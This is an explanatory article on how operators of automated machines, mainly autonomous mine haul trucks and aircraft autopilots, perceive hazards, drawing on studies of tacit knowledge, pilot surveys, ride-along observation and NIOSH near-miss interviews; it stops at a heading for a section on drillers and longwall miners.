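# How Operators in Automating Industries View the Risks of the Machines They Run

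## Operators, automated machines and knowledge gained on the job

Many industries now use machines that do part or all of a task people once controlled by hand. Autopilots hold an aircraft's course, software drives some trains, and driverless trucks at large surface mines carry ore from the excavator to the crusher. People still work with all of these machines. An operator is anyone who drives, flies, supervises or works beside such a machine as part of a job. Operators include airline pilots, miners who watch a fleet of trucks on a screen, and drivers of the water carts that share the trucks' road.

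Operators usually see a machine work in a wider range of weather, dust and traffic than its designers do. Some of what they learn concerns hazards, such as a ramp that turns slippery or an alarm that sounds so often that people stop reacting to it. Researchers in psychology, ergonomics and sociology have studied this knowledge since about 1950. They ask whether the operators are right and whether the people who design machines or write rules hear from them.

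Automation can still improve safety overall. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, drew on visits to mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States. They judged that driverless haul trucks appear to have a collision risk an order of magnitude lower than that of manual trucks. They also listed new hazards, including software errors, lost radio links, declining manual skill and too much trust in the machine. Operators' warnings mostly concern these new hazards, which are probably smaller than the ones automation has removed.

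### How far automation has spread in mining

In *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), the market research firm GlobalData reports that it tracked 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026. China had the most, with 3,843, followed by Australia, Canada and Chile. The total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, so it overstates the number that run without a driver.

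The number of autonomous trucks has grown very fast, mostly in China. Mining Technology, a trade publication, reported GlobalData's earlier counts for China, which were 562 trucks in 2024 and 2,090 in July 2025. Australia's count rose from 927 to 1,024 over the same period. Another firm, cited by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, had counted 1,070 autonomous trucks worldwide in 2022 and forecast more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. GlobalData's total for 2025 was above 3,800, although the two firms may not count the same things.

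Most mining machines still have a driver. An undated GlobalData estimate in Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* put autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely operated machines at 4.2% of the world's mine trucks, surface drills and underground loaders. About two thirds of the trucks work in China, which the researchers Haight and Burgess-Limerick did not visit.

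### The machines and the people around them

In a manual machine, a person in the cab controls every movement. The excavators that load haul trucks are still manual, with software that only assists the driver. The operator of a remote-controlled machine also controls every movement, but from outside the machine, through cameras and a radio link. Some mines use remote-controlled bulldozers on stockpiles, where loose material can engulf a machine and anyone inside.

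A semi-autonomous machine does some phases of the job alone. The usual mining example is the load-haul-dump vehicle, a loader for underground tunnels. A person in a control room fills its bucket by remote control and then switches it to autonomous mode (a mode is a state in which the machine follows one particular set of rules). The loader then drives to the dump point, empties the bucket and returns for the next load. An autonomous machine, such as a driverless haul truck, does the whole routine cycle without anyone at the controls. People are still involved, and one control-room operator told a researcher about looking after roughly 25 trucks. Workers also sometimes climb into an autonomous truck and drive it by hand, for instance to recover it after a stop, so the categories are not fixed.

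Operators work with these machines from three places. Some stay in the cab or beside the machine. At one underground metal mine, the operator stays with an automated drill because it cannot handle all the ground conditions there. Others sit in a control room, which may be at the mine or far away. Evans, in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, describes Rio Tinto's centre near Perth Airport, which directs trucks, trains and drills more than 1,500 km away. The rest work near the machines in other vehicles, such as water carts, graders and pickups, often with a screen showing where the autonomous trucks are and where they will go next.

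What a person can find out depends on their position. The driver of a water cart can see and feel the state of the road but knows little about the rest of the fleet. The control-room operator can see the fleet on a screen but relies on people in the pit to report the state of the road. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that no single person has all the information needed for safe operation.

### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

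Operators know some things that are hard to describe. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of such tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell," and his first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even be wrong about how she does it.

Polanyi's explanation distinguishes focal awareness from subsidiary awareness. A person has focal awareness of what she attends to (the ride, the patient's illness, the face in the crowd) and subsidiary awareness of the many smaller things she relies on without attending to them. A blind man with a stick relies on the jerks against his palm but notices the kerb at the stick's far end. If he turned his attention to his palm, he would lose track of the kerb. A driver who judges a road through the seat and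 the steering wheel seems to do much the same.

Asking operators what they know may therefore produce inaccurate answers. Polanyi cited an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables these were, they named the wrong ones. Polanyi conceded that such studies covered only a narrow part of the subject. Still, they suggest that an operator can be right that something is dangerous and wrong about why. A warning may therefore deserve attention even if the operator explains it poorly, and an operator's confidence in an explanation is a weak reason to base a design on it.

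Observing people at work can reveal part of their skill. Polanyi accepted that motion studies, which break a skilled movement into its elements, identify acts that the performer could not name. But he thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the elements must still discover the knack of combining them.

Operators can explain some of what they know, so not all of it is tacit. When asked, one remote loader operator told researchers that it is hard to judge on a screen when the bucket has reached the ground. The operator relied on the shake of the camera, a cue that nobody had designed.

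### Work as imagined and work as done

Designers face a related difficulty, since they have to picture a job that other people will do later, somewhere else. Safety researchers call the job as designers or managers imagine it "work as imagined" and the job that people actually carry out "work as done". Hollnagel (2017), in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. He argues that the gap can never fully close, because a plan for the work assumes known and stable conditions, and conditions change outside a few tightly controlled industries. People can easily correct expectations about their own work as the day goes on, but those who plan other people's work get late and partial news of how it went.

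Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a mine with a spiral main tunnel that tried to introduce semi-autonomous loaders and abandoned the project before completing it. The turns off the spiral were very tight, and manual drivers had got round them by forcing the machine through, sometimes striking the rock walls. The automated loaders had a built-in safety margin and stopped whenever they came too near a wall. Production had depended on drivers' willingness to scrape the walls, which no one could have learned from a plan of the tunnels alone.

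Hollnagel advises using the gap between the plan and what people do to learn about the work, rather than forcing people back to the plan or simply rewriting it to match them. That seems right for the spiral mine. The drivers' habit of hitting the walls was good evidence that the turns were too tight for the machine, but not that this was a sound way to drive.

### Two early studies: coal faces and control rooms

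Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published the founding study of mechanised mining in 1951. British collieries had long relied on small groups that dug a short stretch of coal and were responsible for the whole cycle of work. Mechanisation brought the "longwall", a much longer coal face worked by 40 to 50 men over three shifts. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that the change broke jobs into "one-man-one-task roles" and gave coordination to supervisors, who became coercive. Across the industry, productivity did not rise in step with mechanisation, and absenteeism averaged 20%.

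The research began when Bamforth visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire. Miners in a new seam there had proposed their own way of staffing the work, based on practices from before the machines. Groups swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Trist found high productivity, low absenteeism and few accidents, in sharp contrast to the rest of the pit. From this he developed the idea of a socio-technical system, in which results depend on the fit between the equipment and the way people organise themselves around it.

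The comparison is only suggestive. Better roof control had made the new way of mining the seam possible, so the organisation of the work was not the only difference, and Trist was describing the origins of his own theory three decades later. But the study adds something to Polanyi's picture of the skilled individual. Some knowledge of a job belongs to a group that sees the whole of it, and a company can lose that knowledge by dividing the job, even if every worker stays. The miners' self-government survived several new technologies. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, date its final loss to full automation, which came with surveillance systems that let management watch the work.

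In the five-page paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined the role of the operator who remains at the controls after automation. She dealt mainly with process plants and drew some examples from the flight deck. She began with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever he can work out how to, leaving the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that often includes the hardest.

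The operator's remaining work is usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation undermines both tasks. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process, which operators of manual plants would acquire by coming in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

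Monitoring an automated machine is also hard, as experiments had found that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. When a computer makes decisions faster and on more criteria than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

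Her paper is an argument with little data of its own, and how far it applies to a given machine depends partly on a distinction she drew. Some processes can simply be shut down at low cost, while others, such as an aircraft in flight, need someone or something to stabilise them. A haul truck seems to be the first kind because it can stop, but stopping on a wet road can be dangerous. In February 2016, an autonomous truck in Western Australia lost traction on a freshly watered road, braked heavily, slid about 20 metres and came to rest some 4 metres outside its lane.

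### How a designer arrives at a safety requirement

A safety requirement is a stated property that a machine or its use must have so that a hazard is absent or controlled. Designers normally derive these requirements through hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm. Various standards prescribe this analysis. The sliding truck can illustrate this.

1. The designer lists hazards. One entry might read: "truck loses traction on a wet ramp and strikes an occupied vehicle".
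2. The designer estimates the risk, which combines how likely the event is with how bad it would be. In this case the harm could be fatal, and the likelihood depends on rain, slope, speed and how generously the mine waters its roads.
3. The designer chooses a control. Reducing the risk in the design itself is preferable to relying on people's care, so a requirement that the truck slow down when its wheels begin to slip would rank above an instruction that control-room operators reduce speeds after rain.
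4. The designer verifies the control, for example by running empty and loaded trucks down a wet slope and measuring whether they stay in lane.

The last three steps deal only with what the first step identifies. If nobody lists the wet ramp, no one estimates its risk and no test covers it. Operators can help at other points too. For instance, the instruction to slow the trucks after rain works only if someone in the pit notices the wet road and reports it.

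Methods differ in how they identify hazards. Some examine how each component could fail, and these can miss accidents in which nothing breaks. In October 2018, for example, a worker in Western Australia restarted a stopped autonomous truck by hand and drove it up a ramp into the path of another. The first truck had not yet begun to broadcast its position, and the driver had no indication of this. Other methods look for unsafe interactions between working parts, including people. The University of Queensland's *Mining Automation Human Systems Integration* describes a project that tried four methods on three mining cases. Each method found hazards in how people and machines interact, but each had weaknesses, and the researchers suggested combining them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick add that a range of operators should take part in the analysis.

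### Four results an operator's observation can have

Suppose a water-cart driver notices that driverless trucks slide on a certain ramp soon after the cart has passed, and says so. If anyone acts on it, the result can take one of four forms, in order of reach:

1. **A new procedure or training.** The mine tells water-cart drivers to leave dry strips on ramps. The machine is unchanged, and the fix lasts as long as people remember it.
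2. **A change at one site.** The mine rebuilds the ramp, or sets a lower speed for it in its own map. Other mines with the same trucks gain nothing.
3. **A change to the product.** The manufacturer alters the truck's software, sensors or screens for its customers generally, including those whose drivers never noticed the problem.
4. **A binding rule.** A regulator, or a standard that the law makes compulsory, obliges manufacturers or mining companies to control the hazard. A voluntary guideline falls short of this, however sensible its advice.

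The four results are not listed in order of merit. Dry strips may be the best answer to a wet ramp, and a badly drafted rule can do less good than a well-run training day. An observation can also skip steps, or reach a manufacturer and go no further. Crediting operators with any of the four results requires evidence that connects the observation to the change, such as an issue list, a design record or an investigation report, because a manufacturer that fixes a fault after drivers complained may have found it independently.

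## How operators' views are studied

Operators' knowledge can influence a design or a rule only if someone finds out what they know, and Polanyi's work suggests that asking them may not be enough. Researchers often use one of three methods. An attitude scale, which is a list of statements that people agree or disagree with, can reach thousands of operators cheaply. In ride-along observation, a researcher sits beside operators for part of a shift. An incident interview reconstructs one event from an operator's memory, decision by decision. Good examples come from studies of airline pilots and of haul truck drivers who still worked in the cab.

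### A pilot survey repeated after ten years

In the 1980s the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757, who mostly liked its automation although it still surprised them. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward repeated part of this survey among Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a different US airline (*Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, 1999). Their questionnaire had 16 statements about the autopilot and flight computer, 15 of them from Wiener. For each statement, pilots chose one of five answers, scored from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".

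The researchers sent 2,909 surveys to the airline in the fall of 1998, and pilots returned 575, or 19.8%. Thirteen lacked a signed consent form, which left 562. A later paper by the same group gives the number sent as both 2,909 and 2,029, but only 2,909 fits the return rate, so 2,029 is probably a typing error. About four in five pilots did not reply, and their views may have differed from those of the pilots who did.

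The answers closely matched Wiener's, which surprised the researchers because their pilots typically had more than twice as many hours in the aircraft. Answers to "I always know what mode the autopilot/flight director is in" were virtually identical in the two surveys, with a mean of 3.72 in the later one. A few answers differed. Wiener's pilots had mostly rejected the idea that they sometimes felt more like a "button pusher" than a pilot, whereas the later group was divided. The later pilots were also more inclined to say that setting up the automation took longer than flying by hand.

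The one new statement was "I always consult the flight mode annunciator", the display that shows the autopilot's mode. Airlines and manufacturers had been stressing this habit, and the researchers expected some pilots to report the rule instead of their practice. Most pilots agreed with it. Several who admitted they did not always look at the display wrote in the margin that they knew they should. At least on this item, some pilots probably described how they were supposed to work instead of how they actually worked.

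### Shared beliefs and the shape of the answers

Interviews at another airline led the group to doubt that pilots' answers had stayed the same because their experience of automation had stayed the same. The pilots interviewed were about to switch to the Airbus A320, a highly automated aircraft that none of them had yet flown. Some had flown other automated aircraft, while others had flown only older types such as the DC-8, but pilots from both backgrounds voiced the same sorts of concerns.

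In an undated draft, *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, the researchers suggested that airline pilots share a body of beliefs about automation and draw on it when they answer questions. They pieced these beliefs together from the interviews, as chains of cause and effect. In the main chain, the automation does everything, so the pilot does nothing, which makes flying easier but lets skills fade. They then tried to predict how the 562 pilots at the first airline had spread their answers across the five options. Their reasoning had three parts:

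- If a statement calls up beliefs that all point the same way, most pilots will answer alike and the answers will form one peak.
- If the beliefs conflict and different pilots hold different ones, the answers will form two peaks, with few neutral replies.
- If the beliefs conflict within the same pilot, that pilot will tend to choose "neutral", and the answers will gather in the middle.

The first statement on the survey expressed concern about "a possible loss of my flying skills with too much automation". The main chain of beliefs encourages pilots to agree, as does a rule they all know, which requires three landings within 90 days. But pilots take pride in their skill, which makes the worry harder to admit. Many also say they fly by hand to keep their skills up, and they can disagree because they have dealt with the problem. The researchers therefore predicted that the answers would have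 two peaks. The answers had two slight peaks and a mean of 3.43, a little above neutral.

In this example, the share of pilots who agree is a poor measure of the hazard, because "disagree" may come from a pilot who takes skill loss seriously enough to practise or from one who has never thought about it. Flying tests are needed to find out whether pilots' skills do fade.

The researchers made predictions for ten of the 16 statements and got nine right. Someone guessing between one peak and two would get about five right. Several problems weaken this result. The researchers had already published the answers in 1999, so they were not predicting blind, and they counted faint double peaks as successes. They were also inconsistent about the statement on making fewer errors in automated aircraft, scoring their prediction as half right in the text but listing no prediction in the summary table. The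 theory also cannot be used to predict whether conflicting beliefs will produce two peaks or a single one in the middle.

In the 1999 survey, pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and more confidence that they knew the current mode, but total flying hours did not show this pattern. Hutchins and colleagues concluded at the time that attitudes change with experience of automation, but Hutchins's later summary of the project, *A Longitudinal Study of Automation Skill Acquisition in the Airbus A320 Aircraft*, describes the influence of hands-on experience as slight.

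Such a survey probably records both a profession's culture and its members' experience. The researchers conceded that they could not estimate the share of each without other measures. A common worry may still be correct, since pilots may have formed it from real events and passed it on. But a fear that most operators report is more useful as a reason to investigate than as an estimate of how often the feared event happens.

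Answers also vary with nationality. *National Culture and Flight Deck Automation* (Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt, 1997) reports a survey of 5,879 airline pilots in 12 nations. Agreement with statements about automation varied several times more between nations than between airlines in the same nation or between pilots of standard and advanced aircraft. Differences in the machines alone seem unlikely to explain this.

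Differences in attitudes between pilots from different countries may reflect national character, but they may also reflect differences in training, procedures and air traffic control. An attitude scale alone cannot separate these influences. In *What Do Cultural Dimensions Reveal about Flight Deck Operations?*, Hutchins and two colleagues criticised research that looks for fixed national traits. They called this approach "essentialism", the view that a person acquires a culture early in life and keeps it permanently.

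### Riding along with haul-truck drivers

The draft on pilots' beliefs ended by advising researchers to observe normal flights. Stahl, Donmez and Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, took a similar approach in mining. *A Field Study of Haul Truck Operations in Open Pit Mines* (2011) describes their six-day visits to two gold mines in July 2010. They observed 19 haul-truck drivers at work, three of them on night shifts, for 45 to 150 minutes each. They asked questions as they observed, filmed some of the work, and interviewed foremen, shovel operators and engineers.

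The researchers drew some of their findings from behaviour alone. On long hauls, the drivers chatted easily and showed them the truck's features. When the drivers had to back up beside a moving shovel, with only two mirrors to judge the distance, they often stopped talking and dropped every other task. The researchers inferred that this manoeuvre took all of a driver's attention, and advised mines not to impose any other task during it. A questionnaire about the workload of a whole shift could easily have missed this, because most of the shift was undemanding.

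Drivers said the monotony was dangerous. They worked four 12-hour shifts in a row, usually with two 15-minute breaks, and commuted for two to five hours a day. At night they became drowsy and felt as if everything was happening automatically. To stay awake they listened to music, ate, drank and talked to each other by radio. A researcher in the cab is also someone to talk to, so the observers may have seen drivers who were more alert than usual.

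The smaller mine used trucks from two manufacturers, with different brakes. On one type, the pedal braked harder the further the driver pressed it, as in a car. On the other, the pedal applied either full braking or none, and drivers used a lever by the steering wheel to slow down gently. Drivers usually kept to one truck but sometimes had to switch, for instance when a colleague was ill. Someone used to the first type might then press the pedal to slow down a little and get the full force of the brakes. Each design may be safe enough for a driver who uses only that type, but using both at one mine creates a hazard that a manufacturer is unlikely to find if it analyses only its own truck.

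Driverless trucks were still rare in 2010, and the only complex automation at the two mines was the dispatch software. At the larger mine, it used a touchscreen to show each driver which shovel or dump to go to next. Drivers were neutral about it at best. They called it inflexible and a "hassle to operate", and complained that it sent them to the wrong places. One driver ignored her assigned dump, headed for a closer one and phoned the dispatch engineer on the way to have the assignment changed.

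The researchers could not tell from observation alone whether the operator was right to disagree with the software's choice. The software may have chosen poorly, or it may have been following a plan for blending materials that she could not see from the cab. To find out, the researchers would also have needed the dispatch engineer's information.

The same touchscreen system warned drivers when another vehicle was close. It originally sounded an alarm, but the alarm often went off when drivers could see no danger, and they learned to ignore it. The mine replaced the alarm with an on-screen warning, which was less annoying but appeared just as often and was even easier to ignore. Few of the drivers opposed automation in principle, but they wanted software that worked well and that they could influence.

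Riding along with drivers is a good way to discover hazards, but a study of 19 drivers at two mines cannot show how common those hazards are. The researchers called their study exploratory and set no questions in advance. The mining company Barrick Gold helped fund it.

### The same workforce on paper and in discussion

For *Analysis of the Interaction between Human Operator and Automated Dispatch*, Stahl, Donmez and Jamieson spent 20 days at a Nevada gold mine in June and July 2011 to find out why drivers distrusted dispatch software. Of the mine's 150 haul-truck drivers, 86 returned a questionnaire with a seven-point scale. Four groups of five also discussed the software for up to an hour.

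Drivers were noticeably less critical of the software in the questionnaires than in the discussions. Their average questionnaire ratings were 5.05 out of 7 for trust in the software and 5.27 for agreement with its assignments, where 5 meant "slightly agree". In the discussions, drivers said they frequently disagreed with the assignments. They also wanted more information from the system, whereas their questionnaire answers suggested it already told them what they needed. The discussions often began fairly positively and became more critical as people talked.

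Stahl and colleagues thought drivers had grown used to the software's faults and stopped counting them against it. Drivers filled in the questionnaire at the end of a weekly crew meeting, with no introduction to the subject, but each discussion opened with a ten-minute talk about how people and automation interact. The talk may have helped drivers notice problems they had learned to live with. It may also have made them think the researchers wanted criticism. The study cannot distinguish these explanations.

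The trust score alone gave designers little reason to change the system, but answers to more specific questions revealed problems. Drivers gave the lowest score, 3.86, to how well the system reacted to sudden changes. For example, a shovel stops loading for several minutes when it moves forward to keep up with the bank it is digging. The software did not allow for this, so trucks kept arriving and queued with their engines idling. Sixty-eight of the 86 drivers wanted to be able to tell the system about a shovel's status, and 66 wanted to report blocked roads.

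### Reconstructing one remembered incident

Incident interviews can cover events that an observer is unlikely to witness. In *Lessons Learned From Haul Truck Operator Near-Miss Events*, Hoebbel, Bellanca and Hrica (2024), of the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), interviewed 21 haul-truck drivers from seven US surface mines. In fatal haul-truck accidents the driver is most often the victim, so investigators often cannot hear the driver's account, but they can interview drivers after near misses.

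The study used the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues introduced in the 1980s. In the NIOSH version, it works as follows:

1. The driver picks one challenging incident in which his or her own skill and decisions affected the outcome, and describes it in detail.
2. Meanwhile, a researcher places each decision and action on a timeline that the driver can see on a shared screen.
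3. The interviewer asks about each point on the timeline, including what the driver saw, felt and thought.
4. After the interview, the researchers check the timeline against the recording. They then make a table that gives, for each decision, what the driver noticed, how the driver understood the situation, and the reason and wider goal behind the choice.
5. The researchers compare the tables from all the interviews and label each decision with common themes.

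One driver described a near-collision on a dark, foggy night shift at a sand and gravel mine. The crew had agreed on a route. Shortly before the meal break, the driver slowed for a blind right turn and saw a headlight coming from the wrong direction. There was no time to use the radio. The driver hit the foot brake by reflex, felt the truck start to slide and realised the front wheels were locking. A silo stood on one side and a pile of sand on the other. The driver kept the steering wheel straight and pulled the hand brake, because locking the rear wheels is safer than locking the front ones. The other truck passed with its driver on the phone and looking away.

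An ordinary incident report might have recorded only that the driver braked and avoided a collision. The interview captured the cue (the feel of the slide) and the knowledge that made it useful. It also recorded that the driver photographed the scene and told a supervisor, who promised to talk to the other driver. The driver who reported the incident never heard whether anything came of this.

Another driver hit a rut, and the passenger door popped open because of a faulty latch that nobody had reported. He reached over to close it, jerked the steering wheel and nearly went through the bank of earth along the edge of the road into the pit. If he had died, investigators might never have learned about the latch.

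Drivers also watch the berms where they tip their loads. One explained that if a berm is lower than it was on the previous trip, "something's going on underneath the dump that we can't see"; the ground may be giving way. The driver notices the change by remembering how high the berm was. A check against a fixed minimum height could miss the warning, because a berm can sink and still be tall enough to pass.

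The wording of a question can determine whether operators share such knowledge. *Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Inform Future Research and Identify Solutions* (Hrica, Bellanca and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier results from the same NIOSH project, including the remark about the berm. Many drivers at first described their work as routine, but when interviewers asked what changes at the mine, the drivers often talked about spilled rock, slippery roads and the ground around the dump.

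The incident interviews also have weaknesses. The driver with the faulty latch was recalling an event from about 20 years earlier. Detailed questioning may lead people to supply reasons they did not have at the time, and Polanyi's example of the electric shocks shows that people can respond to one cue and name another. The drivers were volunteers, and mine managers had helped find them. At one mine in the earlier study, drivers were reluctant to discuss incidents. A safety professional there suggested this was because someone had lost their job after a recent near-miss report.

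Hoebbel and colleagues identified 203 decisions in the 21 incidents and sorted them into eight themes. The three most common were "know your truck", "situational awareness" and "safety first", each appearing in 20 of the incidents. Themes this broad don't help a designer much. The individual stories seem more useful, because an engineer can inspect a door latch or look for a way to measure whether a berm is sinking.

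### Drivers compared with managers and trainers

In the earlier NIOSH study, Hrica and colleagues also examined whether haul-truck drivers knew of more hazards than other staff did. They asked 31 people at small surface mines to name the top five personal and top five external risks that drivers face. Twelve were drivers, and the other 19 were managers, safety professionals, trainers and maintenance workers. Drivers named an average of 8.1 hazards out of a possible ten, and the others named 9.2.

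Almost everyone mentioned lapses of attention, and most mentioned weather or visibility. The groups differed more on other hazards. Going by the reported percentages, five of the 12 drivers mentioned the condition of the equipment, compared with 14 of the 19 others. Drivers were also less likely to mention poor communication, or fatigue and other problems that people bring to work. With only 12 drivers, a few different answers would change these figures considerably.

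The researchers suggested that some of the drivers' knowledge is tacit. Most drivers talked about inspecting the truck before a shift, even if they did not list its condition as a hazard. When asked about hazards in general, they often said things like "I know it when I see it". Managers and trainers may also have more practice at listing hazards, since they have to explain them to others.

Tacit knowledge cannot explain every gap in drivers' lists of hazards, though. One participant described a truck that was low on engine oil although, according to the inspection book, the driver had checked it that morning. Some drivers may leave a hazard off the list because they check for it without thinking, and others because they do not check for it. Researchers cannot tell which from the list, but they might by watching the inspection.

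One driver at one mine considered fire a significant danger, but no one else there thought it was a critical risk. A safety professional at the mine said that the fire suppression system had always put fires out. Yet one of the project's five early incident interviews was with a driver whose truck had caught fire and whose suppression system had failed to activate. He learned of the fire from a passing driver and escaped by using a wheel as a step.

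## What miners hear, feel and see that sensors and control rooms miss

The haul-truck drivers in the NIOSH interviews avoided accidents by noticing small cues, such as the feel of wheels starting to lock. When a company takes the driver out of the cab, those cues help only if a sensor picks them up and the software or a person elsewhere responds. Otherwise, the machine may run into a hazard a driver would have noticed, even though every part of it works as designed.

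Taking people away from a machine also protects them. In May 2020 a methane explosion at Australia's Grosvenor coal mine seriously burned five miners working at the coal face. So operators who complain that they can no longer hear or feel a machine may not be asking to work beside it again. Designers need to know which of the lost cues to replace, and researchers have tested only a few of them.

### Visits to ten mines

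Most of the evidence about lost cues in mining comes from the 2023 NIOSH-funded report by Haight and Burgess-Limerick. *Mining Automation* (2023), their preliminary presentation of the work, describes a three-year project that looked at countries further along in automation than the United States.

The researchers visited six mines in Australia, two in Chile, one in Sweden and one in Alaska, and two remote operating centres in Chile. Between them the mines used driverless trucks, automated drills, semi-autonomous loaders and bulldozers, an automated train and an automated longwall. The researchers interviewed a range of staff at each site, talked to equipment suppliers, held a focus group with people responsible for truck safety at three multinational companies, and read the incident summaries that the Western Australian regulator publishes.

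This breadth is the report's main strength, because operators of quite different machines described similar losses. However, its description of the method omits the number of people interviewed. Many of the operators' remarks follow phrases such as "it was suggested", so readers cannot tell whether one person made a point or twenty did. The visits are good evidence that operators notice these losses, but much weaker evidence of how often the losses lead to harm.

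### A wet road with and without a driver

Water carts spray mine roads to keep down dust, which blocks drivers' view and can cause lung disease, but too much water makes the roads slippery. Jarrot, in *Measuring friction on haul roads*, cites evidence that most water-cart operators who control the spray by hand apply too much.

Engineers express a road's grip as a coefficient of friction, the greatest force the tyres can exert along the road divided by the weight pressing on them. On Jarrot's scale, a road above 0.45 is safe for all vehicles, haul trucks need caution between 0.35 and 0.45, and a road below 0.25 is extremely hazardous. Jarrot works for a company that sells an app for measuring friction, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Jarrot also concedes that mines measure friction less often than one would expect, so at most mines somebody probably has to judge the road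 by eye or by feel.

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, studied an iron ore mine in Western Australia that was changing over to driverless trucks. Drivers there could easily see the rain getting heavier and slow down. They also warned each other about bad stretches of road. Once the driver has gone, the same adjustment takes several steps:

1. Someone in another vehicle, such as a water cart or a pickup, notices that the road is slippery.
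2. That person tells the control room.
3. The control-room operator, who has no direct view of the road surface, works out which stretch is affected and sets a lower speed for it in the software.
4. The trucks slow down when they reach that stretch.

If any step is delayed, the trucks keep running at normal speed on a slippery road. There may be nobody driving on the ramp when the rain starts, or the control-room operator may be busy with a network fault. Companies are also moving control rooms to distant cities, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick think makes the problem worse.

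The trucks have traction control, which partly replaces the driver's feel for a slide but not the driver's view of the road ahead. A driver who sees a shiny ramp can slow down before reaching it, whereas traction control responds only once the wheels start to slip.

An incident in July 2017 illustrates the difference. An empty autonomous truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. The truck braked and slowed to 9 km/h while staying in its lane. It then strayed from its programmed path, which triggered emergency braking, and slid into the bank of earth beside the road. The event lasted nine seconds. An initial investigation indicated that someone had overwatered the ramp, and engineers who analysed the data found that the truck had operated as designed.

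Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, comment that emergency braking may not have been the best response to a slide. Braking hard when a truck leaves its path can prolong the loss of control on a wet road, though it seems a sensible rule on a dry one. The software had no information about whether the road was wet or dry.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider it possible, "and perhaps probable", that an alert and experienced driver would have recognised the danger and acted. But they say nobody knows whether driverless trucks slide more often than manual ones. Pascoe and colleagues described the ways driverless trucks got into trouble at their mine as "novel and more frequent", although that was a single site.

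Drivers don't prevent every slide. Mining Monthly's *Truck loses bend* describes a manned truck that came round a bend, slid from a wet stretch of road onto a dry one and rolled over. The driver climbed out unhurt. In May 2018 an autonomous truck in Western Australia rolled over in much the same way and landed on the side where a driver would have been sitting. A driver may make a slide less likely, but can be injured if one happens.

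### Can a truck measure the road's grip?

The control room would not have to wait for a report if the truck could measure grip itself, but the limit of a tyre's grip can be measured only when the tyre is close to it. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *High-Slip-Ratio Control for Peak Tire–Road Friction Estimation Using Automated Vehicles*, point out that the mild braking and acceleration of ordinary driving produce too little slip for this. They propose that automated vehicles make their wheels slip on purpose during empty runs. Haul trucks drive back empty from every dump, so the idea might suit mines, though making the wheels slip on a wet ramp could itself cause a truck to slide.

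Road cars have the same difficulty. According to *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (2026), collision-avoidance calculations assume a dry road to prevent false alarms. The paper treats it as an open question whether a car can reliably determine the state of the road from data recorded while cruising.

Researchers have estimated friction quite accurately in easy conditions. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes a method that treats a large difference between the vehicle's commanded and actual speeds as slip, and estimates friction from the highest acceleration measured while the vehicle was not slipping. The estimates came within 5–10% of measurements with a force gauge. But the vehicle was a one-tenth-scale racing car on indoor tile and cardboard, and the researchers left wet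 surfaces for future work. A thesis on full-size autonomous trucks, *Development and validation of a friction estimation model for collision avoidance manoeuvres*, estimates grip from wheel slip and describes safe manoeuvring near the limits of grip as a critical challenge.

A mine would need evidence that such methods work for a heavy truck on watered dirt. Until it has that evidence, it could follow Jarrot's advice to set a minimum friction for each ramp and corner and to test the road after rain or grading. This would replace a person's impression with a measurement, but someone would still have to go out and take the measurement.

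### Tumbleweed and other objects on the road

Drivers also recognise what is lying in the road. Pascoe and colleagues found that the driverless trucks at their mine could not tell a tumbleweed from a lane divider or from a vehicle without tracking equipment. Treating every object as a possible vehicle is cautious, and a needless stop usually only wastes time, but a number of trucks slid out of their lanes after suddenly detecting something. A harmless plant can therefore cause a dangerous manoeuvre, and the danger is presumably greater on a wet road.

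The researchers examined 998 incidents. The most frequent hazard was driver awareness for manual trucks and road conditions, including objects on the road, for driverless trucks. Automation seems to have removed many lapses of attention but made the trucks more dependent on a clear, dry road.

The driverless trucks also failed to detect some real obstacles. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard that object detection did not work well in reverse and that trucks had backed into things. The tumbleweed finding may be out of date, since the incidents ended in 2018 and object-recognition software has improved a great deal since then. Wet roads seem a more lasting problem, because that software does not measure how much grip a truck has.

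### What drillers and longwall miners hear

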